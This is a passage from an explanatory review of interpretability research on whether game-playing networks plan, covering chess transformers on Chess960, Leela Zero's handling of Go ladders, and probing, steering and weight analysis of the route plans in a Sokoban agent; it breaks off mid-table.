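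In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the 270-million-parameter network's activations to detect six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. They applied the probes to 240 Chess960 positions that expert players had labelled. Accuracy fell for every idea and every type of probe. The abstract gives the fall as 10–20%, but the detailed results show drops of about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The largest was for knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign of memorised patterns. It could also mean that the probes were overfitted to ordinary positions, and in any case the six ideas concern the present board more than future moves.

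Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, measured how well a network of this size plays Chess960. They trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it came third of six, 115 rating points above Stockfish's level 2. In Chess960 it came fifth, 124 points below the same opponent. Its expected score against level 2 therefore fell from about 66% to about 33%. Unfamiliar openings can't fully explain the drop, because a full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game.

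In Chess960, 99.36% of the network's moves were still legal. On Lichess, where it played people and bots, its ratings in the two forms of chess were nearly the same (1550 and 1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

Another of their tests is closer to p.b.'s question about new combinations. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network found the entire solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. Its tactical skill evidently carries over to sets of pieces it never trained on. It did far worse on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, where only 2% of its moves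 matched Stockfish's first choice. White probably has many winning moves with that much extra material, so the match rate understates how well the network played.

These results suggest that much of the networks' skill depends on familiar kinds of position, but they don't show how much of it is look-ahead. A network that calculated a few moves ahead would also get worse at Chess960, because it would still need learned judgement to choose which moves to consider and to evaluate the resulting positions. A more direct test would repeat the patching and probing experiments on T82 with Chess960 positions, or with slightly altered rules. Cruz lists tests of this kind as future work.

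### Does a stronger player use deeper layers?

If a network calculates step by step, with each layer building on the one before, longer calculations should need more layers. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters about the same. Accuracy on puzzles rose from 54.7% with two layers to 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen, then fell to 79.5% with thirty-two. Some depth clearly helps, but the gains stopped long before a search for chess tactics would run out of moves to consider.

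*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines this question in a single network, Maia-3, which was trained to imitate human players, including their mistakes. The network takes a player's rating as one of its inputs, so Litman could raise the skill setting from 700 to 2500 without changing its parameters. The version studied has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with sixteen attention heads each.

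At each setting, Litman ablated every head in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. If *m*ₗ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer *l*, the average depth of the computation is

*D* = Σ *l* · *m*ₗ / Σ *m*ₗ

The main test used forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, here the king and queen. As the skill setting rose from 700 to 2500, *D* increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. *D* rose at each of the eighteen steps for all four pieces.

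The details of this result favour an explanation other than stronger players calculating further ahead, although Litman notes a parallel with research in which human planning depth grows with expertise. Quiet moves and outright blunders also shifted to deeper layers, though by less than forks. The length of a mate made no clear difference. Compared with the network's best alternative in the same position, the extra shift was 0.15 layers for a mate in one, 0.10 for a mate in two and 0.12 for a mate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the deeper layers were adding moves to a calculation, the longer mates should have shifted more.

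The type of tactic mattered much more. For knight forks, one head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every skill level, while one head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 became four to eight times as influential as the skill setting rose. The layer 5 head seems to link valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them. So a higher skill setting brings in more specialised detectors, which is closer to p.b.'s picture than to a longer search. Maia-3 imitates people, including their habits and errors, so T82 may not work the same way.

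### Ladders in Go

Go has a tactic, the ladder, that seems to require a long calculation. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to do this with every move, and the defender can only escape by adding another stone to the group. The stones zigzag diagonally across the board until they reach the edge, where the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. That stone, called a ladder breaker, can be far from where the ladder starts.

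Beginners learn ladders early, but Go programs have struggled with them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders despite its superhuman strength. KataGo, one of the strongest open-source programs, avoided the problem because its developers give the network precomputed information about ladders as input, including a marker for each move that would catch the opponent in one (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019).

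Leela Zero, an open-source Go program built on DeepMind's published design, gets no such help. In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Du (2023) investigated how its largest network judges ladders in a single pass, using 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

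The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, where a channel is a grid holding one number for every point on the board. Du copied activations from the boards with a breaker into the runs without one. For ladders running in one diagonal direction, copying a single channel, number 118, in only the first five layers closed 79.9% of the gap between the two log probabilities. This changed 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers. Copying the next most important channel closed 15.7% of the gap.

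The timing also suggests that the network doesn't play the ladder out one move at a time. Information in this network can travel at most two points in any direction per layer, so the distant breaker in Du's example needs at least four layers to affect the ladder move. Channel 118 differed sharply between the two boards about as soon as that limit allowed.

Channel 118 also responds to a breaker when there is no ladder. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely, but the channel looked nearly the same. The channel may only register that a stone lies along a certain diagonal, which other parts of the network use when a ladder is possible. Ladders in the other three directions seem to have similar channels, whereas a general procedure for following moves would not need a separate channel for each direction. How the network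 computes channel 118 is still unclear. The 154 earlier components that Du identified as important accounted for only about 40% of its effect.

The ladder is a real example of the multi-move patterns p.b. had in mind. It always unfolds in the same shape, so a network can judge the result correctly by checking for a stone in the right place, without calculating or representing the dozens of moves in between. Du also found that the network judged ladders worse when they started out unusually short or long, and suggested that long ones are rare in training because players seldom play them out.

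Other work on Go has found stored shapes that are harder to explain. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023), researchers extracted combinations of stones that affected a value network's estimate and showed them to professional-level players. Some matched what the players already believed, such as that a stone wastes a move when its neighbours already do its job. Others confused them, including a group of three stones that the network treated as good for White.

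## How was a plan found inside a Sokoban agent trained without a model of the game?

T82 seems to look ahead about seven moves, whereas a typical Sokoban level takes around 30 steps. Researchers began looking for a plan inside DRC, the agent that learned Sokoban from reward alone, because it plays better when it has to wait.

### An agent that gains from waiting

In 2019, Guez and colleagues reported that DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion steps of training, while I2A, an agent with a built-in learned model of the game, solved 84%. They also collected medium-difficulty levels by training a small version of DRC that lost its memory at every step and keeping the levels it failed to solve in ten attempts. On these levels, DRC gained about 5% from standing still, which is more suggestive of planning than its score on ordinary levels. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing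 from the same delay, so the benefit depends on how the network uses the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues later trained their own copy of the agent and examined where the gain comes from. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7%, but with more than 16 the rate fell slightly again. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, its typical mistake without them was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes.

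Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes delays itself by walking in a small circle and returning to where it started without touching a box. Every step carries a small penalty, so a well-trained agent should have lost this habit unless it brought some benefit. Of the 13,702 cycles they collected, most began in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake can do the most damage.

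Three experiments suggest that the cycles serve as thinking time:

- When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- When they replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually carried on as before. In at least 60% of levels, it followed the same path for 30 steps or more.
- They retrained the agent with an extra action, standing still, that cost less than moving. The cheaper they made it, the more the agent stood still, but the total time it spent on cycles and standing still hardly changed.

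A few cycles may still be accidents. And none of this tells us what the network computes while the player walks in circles.

### Two facts about every square

Bush and colleagues began with a guess about the form a plan would take. The network's internal state has the same 8 by 8 layout as the puzzle, and a push affects only neighbouring squares. The network might therefore store its plan square by square, like arrows on a map. They tested for two facts about each square:

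- **Agent approach direction:** whether the player will step onto this square again before the level ends and, if so, the direction from which it will next enter.
- **Box push direction:** whether the player will push a box off this square again and, if so, which way the next one will go.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Suppose the player will push a box three squares to the right, onto a target. The box's current square and the next two have the box direction "right", and the target has "never". Once the box leaves a square, that square changes to "never", unless another box will cross it later.

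These labels describe the future, so the researchers could assign them only after the agent had finished a level. They ran the agent on 3,000 levels to train the probes and on another 1,000 to test them.

To classify a square, a probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds at that square. It has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. Five weighted sums of one square's numbers are far too little to find a route around walls. If the probe correctly predicts that a box will cross an empty square from right to left, the network must already have encoded that information in the square's 32 numbers.

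Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because the player never pushes a box across most squares and a probe could do well by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For "left", for example, *P* is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and *R* is the share of the true "left" squares that the probe finds. At layer 2, the box probe had *P* = 0.92 and *R* = 0.93 for "left", which gives an F1 of 0.92. The F1 scores for the other three directions were between 0.91 and 0.93. The player's own movements were harder to read, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.83 at the same layer.

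For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, giving it only the content of the square, such as a wall, a box or empty floor. For box pushes, it scored 0.31 on "right" and zero on the other three directions. It could hardly do better, because it had to give the same answer for every square with a box on it.

A probe that reads the surrounding 3 by 3 patch is a fairer test. The wider view raised the scores for box directions to between 0.40 and 0.42 on the raw board, but it raised them only slightly on the network's activations, to between 0.93 and 0.94 at layer 2. So the network had already computed most of the information the probe reads, and it stores information about a square mainly at that square.

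Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of the actions it will take at each of the next ten steps. Their probes had 10,240 weights and took in a layer's entire internal state, but predicted these actions only a little better than probes on the raw board did. The network doesn't seem to store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

A map of arrows shows which way to push each box, but not which box to push first. If the player will cross a square several times, the map holds only the next crossing. It becomes a sequence of actions only as the agent follows it. The map fits Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan well, because the definition is about what the agent will do in a given future situation, not at a given time.

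### Routes from both ends

When Bush and colleagues decoded every square at once, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths had mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle, but the agent mostly corrected them within a few steps. The box routes had far fewer errors than the player's path. The researchers suspect that the agent works out the box routes first and then adds the walking needed to carry them out.

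The network runs through its layers three times before each action, and each run is called a "tick". The researchers decoded the plan after each tick to watch it form. In some levels, the path grew forward from a box towards a target, while in others it grew backward from a target to a box. Often two partial paths met in the middle, and several routes could grow during the same tick.

Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that works from the start and the goal at the same time. It can be much faster than searching from one end, because two short searches usually examine fewer positions than one long one. Most planning programs in reinforcement learning, including those that use Monte Carlo tree search, only search forward, partly because it's often unclear which final positions to work back from. In Sokoban, the targets are obvious places to start a backward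 search.

The agent also dropped routes that would not work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, the shortest route to a target. But the box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have got past it to push it around the corner or to reach another box. Over the next few ticks, arrows marking a longer route replaced those through the corridor.

In another level, the agent at first planned to push the upper-left and lower-left boxes to the same target. The upper-left box could not reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the agent kept that box's route and redirected the lower-left box to a target at the top right.

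Each pairing of a box with a target therefore works as a subgoal, a step toward finishing the level. The reward encourages this structure because the agent earns reward for each box on a target and for finishing the level. The second example also shows that the agent can change a subgoal to suit the rest of the plan. The lower-left box could have reached the contested target, but putting it there would have made the level impossible to finish.

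However, the pairings are visible only as paths on the map. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict which box and which target the agent would deal with next. The probes had F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.54, respectively, but editing the activations to change these predictions altered the agent's behaviour accordingly in only about 5% of cases. Researchers can therefore see which box goes to which target, but they have not found a good way to control the order in which the agent moves the boxes.

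If the agent searches for routes between boxes and targets, it should also try to do so on boards unlike those it was trained on. Bush and colleagues removed the player from the board, so that no action had any effect, and the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels, the completed plan faded after many steps, and the researchers don't know why. The agent also formed workable plans on boards with five or six boxes instead of four.

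Bush and colleagues then changed the walls while the agent was playing. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the agent found another way in all five published examples. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the agent used it in only three of five. They suggest that the network may mark some routes as finished and stop working on them.

These repairs are the main evidence for the hardest of the three conditions for planning, that the agent evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences. But Bush and colleagues observed them in a small number of levels built to make plans easy to see, and don't report how often each kind occurs. A simple local rule that erases arrows leading to a dead end could also produce some of these repairs.

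Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious about calling the process a search. They saw the agent replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it holds several complete plans, gives each a value and picks the best. A probe meant to read out the value of a plan failed. The benefit of thinking time also showed no relation to the number of positions A*, a standard search program, had to examine to solve the level. They have low confidence in this conclusion because the network might search in a way their tests would miss, and settling the question requires examining the weights that build the plan.

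### What the extra time does

Bush and colleagues used the probes to study what happens while the agent waits. They made it stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The F1 scores rose over the 15 ticks in all three layers, for both the player's movements and the boxes'.

This score measures how closely the plan matches what the agent goes on to do, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it. The researchers treat the score as a measure of the plan's quality. Since the agent solves nearly all ordinary levels, a closer match usually does mean a better plan.

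A set of levels with corridors gives a more direct test. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. To avoid this, the agent must account for the far box before its first push.

If a path grows backward from the far end, a longer corridor should require more time. Bush and colleagues made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor, and one, two and three steps for the successively longer ones. In the decoded plans, the player's path at first leads straight into the near box, while another path grows back from the far end. When that second path reaches the entrance, the plan changes to move the near box out of the way.

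The pattern that spreads across the board here is a route that the player will later walk. So even if waiting helps only because the pattern needs time to spread, as an earlier objection suggested, the agent could still be planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar changes when the agent paced on its own. They compared each step of a cycle with the same step number in another level. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at the matching steps. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere, and the plan grew by about two squares per step instead of 1.4. A poor plan has more room to improve, so this faster growth is weaker evidence than the experiments that replaced cycles with thinking steps. But it fits the idea that the agent paces when its plan isn't ready.

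The plan and the benefit from extra thinking steps also appear together during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes on each copy, because the agent's future moves change as it learns, and counted how many more medium-difficulty levels the copy solved when given five thinking steps. The copies whose activations represented future moves most clearly also tended to benefit most from the thinking steps.

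Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation can't show that one causes the other. In a closer comparison, the copies that gained the most levels also had the plans that improved most during the extra ticks. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, most of the benefit from waiting appeared within 70 million steps. It later levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned when to pause without being forced to.

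### Editing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the map by editing it with the simplest kind of steering. To set the answer for a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the activations at that square.

The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each set made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. Every level had a short route and a longer one. In the first set these were routes for walking to the boxes, and in the second they were routes for pushing one of the boxes to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and put an arrow at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

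As a control, they made the same edits with probes that had random weights of a similar size. The percentages below are averages over five trained or five random probes:

| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
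| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well in some cases, but their results varied widely. For the player's route at layer 3, the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, larger than the average. Presumably some random edits steered the agent away from the short route, and in these levels that left only the long one. The contrast is clearest for the box routes at layer 3, where random edits almost never worked.

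When the researchers decoded the plan after an edit, the rest of the arrows had usually changed to follow the longer route, so the agent was not just swerving at the edited squares.

In another experiment, the edits made the agent play better, which a crude disturbance is unlikely to do. Bush and colleagues used 200 more levels, each with a corridor that the agent could easily seal by mistake. The agent failed all of them without extra thinking time and solved most of them with it. They then added a single arrow at the corridor's entrance to represent the player walking in later. At layer 2, this edit often let the agent solve the level without the extra time. It supplied the part of the plan that the network would otherwise have needed several more ticks to reach.

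Taufeeque and colleagues object that these are toy levels. They repeated the test on about 24,000 moments from hard standard levels, using the more precise editing method described earlier. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3% of the time. Edits to the player's direction worked 7.1% of the time, far below the 90% or more in the handcrafted levels.

Part of the gap may come from the method. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the box or player currently stood, so the old plan remained everywhere else. Bush and colleagues had marked the whole short route as closed. When Bush and colleagues left out that step, success fell much more for the player's route than for the box's. Both sets of results suggest that the box routes are the core of the plan, and that the network can easily recompute the player's path to fit them.

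The agent often ignored edits that would have pushed a box against a wall where it would get stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%. Some increase would be expected simply because three attempts succeed more often than one. But if the agent does reject harmful edits, the network must be checking them against the rest of the board, which supports the claim that it evaluates its plans.

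Teams of AI agents have partly replicated the earlier findings. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the teams a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms plans. The teams had no web access and did not receive the earlier findings, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts. On average, the teams recovered 75.8% of these parts. They did best on probing and worse on steering, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends.

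The underlying language models may have seen the original paper in training, but memory alone is an unlikely explanation because other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2%. Chung also worked on the original study, and the aim was to test AI researchers, not the Sokoban result. Still, the plan was apparently clear enough for others to find without being told what to look for.

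### Other networks and Mini PacMan

DRC suits this kind of plan unusually well because its memory has the shape of the board and it can keep working on a plan from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers. This common type of image network has no memory, so it has to rebuild any plan from the current board before every action.

The ResNet also stored future movements square by square. The box probes improved until about the tenth block and the player probes until about the sixteenth, and both then got worse. This fits the suspicion that the network computes the box routes before the player's route. The plan also seemed to develop from block to block, much as DRC's does from tick to tick. In the four levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, it was complete by the tenth block in two and still wrong in the other two.

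Edits to the ResNet worked very well in the first block, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. The researchers had to multiply the probe's weights by four for this. They suggest that an early draft of the plan is easier to change than a finished one. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan in a ResNet and could use it to steer the network's behaviour, so a network does not need memory to form a plan.

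The evidence outside Sokoban is much thinner. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes for the agent's approach direction, as defined for Sokoban, found little. After some experimentation, the researchers had more success predicting which squares the player would cross in the next 16 steps.

The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, often leading to a power pill or a ghost that the player could eat. But the paths had no fixed length, and the agent changed large parts of them more often than in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues call the probing results very preliminary and did not report any attempt to steer this agent. They suspect the 16-step window only roughly matches what the network represents, because its plans seem to extend to the next pill or ghost, however many steps that takes.

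## How does the Sokoban network build, prune and choose its plan?

Probes can read the Sokoban agent's plan from its activations, but they don't show how the network produces it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same from level to level. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they worked out much of the procedure used by the copy of DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues had trained for their 2024 paper.

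Roughly, the network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets. It lengthens them square by square until they meet, and erases pieces that run into a wall. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one.

### Layers, channels and kernels

The network receives each level as a tiny picture with one coloured pixel per square. An encoder turns the picture into a first set of activations and passes them to the three recurrent layers. Each layer has 32 channels, which are grids with one number per square, for a total of 96. The network runs through the three layers three times per action, making nine rounds of computation. Each run is called a tick, and on each new tick the first layer also receives the third layer's output from the previous tick. A small network at the end then uses the third layer's output to choose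 the move.

The network passes information between squares through kernels, which are 3 by 3 grids of weights. To update a square, it multiplies the values on that square and its eight neighbours by the kernel's nine weights and adds up the results. It uses the same kernel on every part of the board, so a rule it learns for one square applies to all the others. Information can travel only one square per round, except through a shortcut that sends a mixture of each channel's average and maximum to the whole board.

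Each layer uses its kernels to compute four numbers for every square and channel, called the gates *i*, *j*, *f* and *o*. All four depend on the encoder, on another layer's output and on the layer's own previous state. They update the layer's memory *c* and its hidden state *h*, which is the part that other layers read:

*c*ₜ = *f* · *c*ₜ₋₁ + *i* · *j*

*h*ₜ = *o* · tanh(*c*ₜ)

Tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The gates *i* and *o* can be negative, so a channel can store a negative value on a square. The network uses these negative values to mark moves that won't work.

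To simplify their task, Taufeeque and colleagues checked which of these quantities the network needs. Replacing the old memory *c* with its average at the start of every step reduced performance by about 21%, and doing the same to *f* reduced it by less than 3%. Replacing *i*, *j*, *o* or *h* in this way left the network unable to solve any level, so the researchers concentrated on those four.

### Path channels

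The researchers inspected the 96 channels one by one and found that many directly represent parts of the plan. They call these path channels. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that if a box is there, the player will push it right. Other path channels do the same for the player's own steps or combine several directions.

| Group | Number of channels | What they represent |
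|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the player will leave a square |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more of these directions together |
| Next action | 8 | The player's very next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mainly targets, and sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | No pattern the researchers could recognise |

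The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other 37 mostly hold short-lived information.

Some path channels mark a planned push with a negative number, and in most of them the plan is slightly offset from the real board, usually by one square. To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from five facts about the present board and twelve about future moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when they used the present board alone. Even with future moves included, the labels leave a good part of each channel's behaviour undescribed.

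Several channels represent the same direction, partly because they cover different stretches of time. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict those from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan two different pushes from one square. Suppose the player will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The short-term "right" channel is active there and keeps the short-term "down" channel low through the gate *j*. The later push is stored in a long-term "down" channel. After the first push, the "right" activation disappears, and the "down" signal can pass from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The probes that Bush and colleagues trained could not have revealed this, because their labels cover only the next time a box leaves each square.

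The weights also fit the earlier suspicion that the agent plans the box routes before its own walking route. One set of kernels copies the activations of a "box-down" channel into an "agent-down" channel and shifts them up one square, to where the player must stand to push the box down. Four of the next-action channels then pick out the move planned for the player's current square. The other four spread that move across the whole board, where the final part of the network can read it.

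### Starting and lengthening a route

Because the encoder contains only additions and multiplications by fixed weights, the researchers could merge its steps into a single 9 by 9 kernel for each gate and see what that kernel responds to. In the box-movement channels, these kernels activate a few squares ahead of a box in the channel's direction. Around a target, they activate the squares from which a box could arrive. A "box-right" channel therefore begins with a short segment to the right of the box and another to the left of the target.

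The next step belongs to what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. Take one row of the board, with its squares numbered from left to right. Let *R*(*x*) be the "box-right" activation on square *x*, and *D*(*x*) the "box-down" activation. In an idealised form, each round adds to *R*(*x*) the amount

*w* · *R*(*x* − 1) + *w* · *R*(*x* + 1) + *u* · *D*(*x* + 1)

The first term extends a route forward. If the player will push a box right from the previous square, the box will arrive on *x*, and the player may push it right again. The second extends a route backward. If the player will push a box right from the next square, the box may have come from *x*. The last term allows a turn, since a box pushed right from *x* lands on *x* + 1 and can go down from there. A similar term covers a box that arrives from above. The weights for turning (*u*) are smaller than those for going straight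 (*w*), so the network usually turns a route only when it has to.

These shifts encode some of the game's rules. A "right" push moves a box one square to the right, and the kernel moves the activation one square in the same direction. In reinforcement learning, a rule that gives the result of each action is called a transition model. Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that DRC's model-free training produced part of one, since they found a representation of the change in position but not a complete prediction of the next board.

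The formula simplifies the network. The researchers found its pattern by averaging over many kernels. Many individual kernels show the pattern, but most show a version that is displaced or has an extra square or two.

A route can still grow by several squares per action, because each layer has its own copies of the path channels and can add a square in turn. On a board of 20 by 20 squares, the segments reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. The hidden state keeps the unfinished segments, and the network extends them on the next step. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, saw this effect in similar Sokoban agents that go through their layers only once per action. An agent with four layers at first had a more complete plan than one with two, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few steps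 and played almost as well.

### Walls and dead ends

The extension kernels alone would continue a route through a target and into the wall behind it. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values where a route has to stop. Both effects were visible in one "box-right" channel, where the extension kernels' output spread onto the squares of the box and the target, and the negative values cancelled it.

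The encoder also erases the parts of the plan that the player has carried out. When a box or the player appears on a new square, the encoder adds a value of the opposite sign to the old activation, which removes the arrow for the last move.

Negative values also let the network abandon a route it has already started, which Taufeeque and colleagues call backtracking. The extension kernels multiply the value on a neighbouring square, so they spread negative values as well as positive ones. The backward kernels carry a negative value from the end of a route towards its beginning, and the forward kernels carry one from the beginning towards the end. In either case the route fades, and a weaker alternative can grow.

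They followed one case on the 20 by 20 board, where a segment was growing backward from the target:

1. At a junction, D1, the segment could go straight on or turn. The weights for going straight are larger, so it went straight.
2. At D2 it met a wall and turned.
3. At D3 it met another wall. The gate *o* became strongly negative there, and so did the "box-right" channel.
4. The negative value spread back from D3 towards D2 and weakened the route at D1.
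5. The other branch at D1 became active, grew, and joined the segment coming from the box.

The network finished its route about four steps after the collision at D3. Taufeeque and colleagues then repeated the run but forced the values near D3 to be positive. This time the network never removed the bad route, and its plan went through the wall.

A broader test used moments from 512 levels when the activation on a planned square fell by more than half in one step, just after the activation on a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels. The researchers attribute the difference to the other purposes negative values serve in short-term channels, which include choosing between directions and avoiding pushes that would trap a box.

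The forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler relative of this method, found in work from early 2023 that led to the Sokoban research. A network trained on mazes fills dead ends with negative values and works inward. At a junction, it continues with a negative value if all the branches it has filled are negative, and with a positive value if one is positive. This always works in a maze without loops. Sokoban boards have loops and open floor, and on these the Sokoban network sends negative values back along the routes it has begun to draw.

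One doubt about the repairs that Bush and colleagues observed was that they might come from a simple local rule that erases arrows leading to a dead end. The weights suggest that the network uses a rule of this kind. But when repeated over many rounds, the rule lets a wall at D3 change the choice at D1, several turns away. If evaluating a plan means letting its later consequences count for or against its earlier steps, this backtracking does so for one kind of consequence, a blocked route.

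### Choosing between two equal routes

Sometimes nothing is wrong with either of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down, in the same number of pushes. A smaller version is easy to work through by hand:

```
 box    a      b
  c    wall    d
  e     f    target
```

There are walls below the bottom row and to the right of the last column. There is free floor above and to the left, so the player can get behind the box. Each route takes four pushes.

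The encoder first marks both "down" and "right" on the box's square. It also marks "right" on *f* and "down" on *d*, because one push from either square puts the box on the target. (The real encoder can mark a few squares at a time.)

In the next round, the forward kernels copy "down" from the box's square to *c* and "right" from the box's square to *a*. The backward kernels copy "right" from *f* to *e* and "down" from *d* to *b*. Both routes are now complete. A negative value stops "down" from spreading on from *c* to *e*, because a box pushed down from *e* would hit the wall. The target stops "right" from spreading past *f*.

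Every square on the two routes now has one direction, except the box's own square, which has two. The winner-takes-all step chooses between them. On each square, the kernels between the short-term channels subtract each direction's activation from the others, so a small lead grows. This subtraction doesn't apply to the long-term channels, so a later push from the same square can remain in the plan.

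With two perfectly equal routes there is no lead to begin with. The network breaks the tie because its weights are slightly lopsided: each direction also supports itself, and "down" does so more strongly than "right". Some invented numbers show the effect. Let *D* and *R* be the two activations on the box's square, both starting at 0.50, and let each round compute

*D*′ = 2.1 · *D* − *R*

*R*′ = 1.9 · *R* − *D*

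with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1. After one round, *D* is 1.05 − 0.50 = 0.55 and *R* is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. After two rounds they are about 0.71 and 0.31, and after three they are 1 and 0. The box will go down first. The "right" arrow on *a* loses the support it had from the box's square, and the rest of that route fades after it. If both self-supporting weights were exactly 2, the activations would stay at 0.50 and the network would never decide.

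In the real network, both routes were visible at the second tick of the first step. Four ticks later, the network had settled on "down" for the box's square, as in the example with invented numbers. When the researchers zeroed the kernels that connect the "box-down" and "box-right" channels, both routes stayed active. Similarly, *D* and *R* both climb to 1 in the invented example without the subtracted terms.

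The network seldom needs this kind of tie-break when two routes differ in length. Each round adds about one square, so the two ends of the shorter route normally meet first, and the completed route becomes strong enough to suppress the longer one.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent holds several complete plans and picks the best. Analysis of the weights shows that the agent is closer to search than the probes had suggested, because the network can hold two complete routes for a box and select one. But it selects on individual squares, by comparing the strengths of activations, and the later paper describes no mechanism that evaluates a whole solution for four boxes. The paper likens those activations to a value function, although they don't track the reward used in training.

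### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on the path channels to store its plan, since even a detailed explanation could describe something the network doesn't use. At each step, they set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute it from the current picture and the untouched channels. The channel could still help with the present move, but it couldn't carry information from one step to the next.

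Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 path channels, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The path channels evidently hold most of what the network needs to remember, though the others hold something useful too.

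In a second test, the researchers changed the plan to see whether the agent would follow it. At 10,000 moments from standard levels, they edited the channels according to the channels' labels to try to make the agent take a different action. They counted a success if this worked for at least one alternative action, the same generous standard used for the box probes' 2024 score of 82.5%.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
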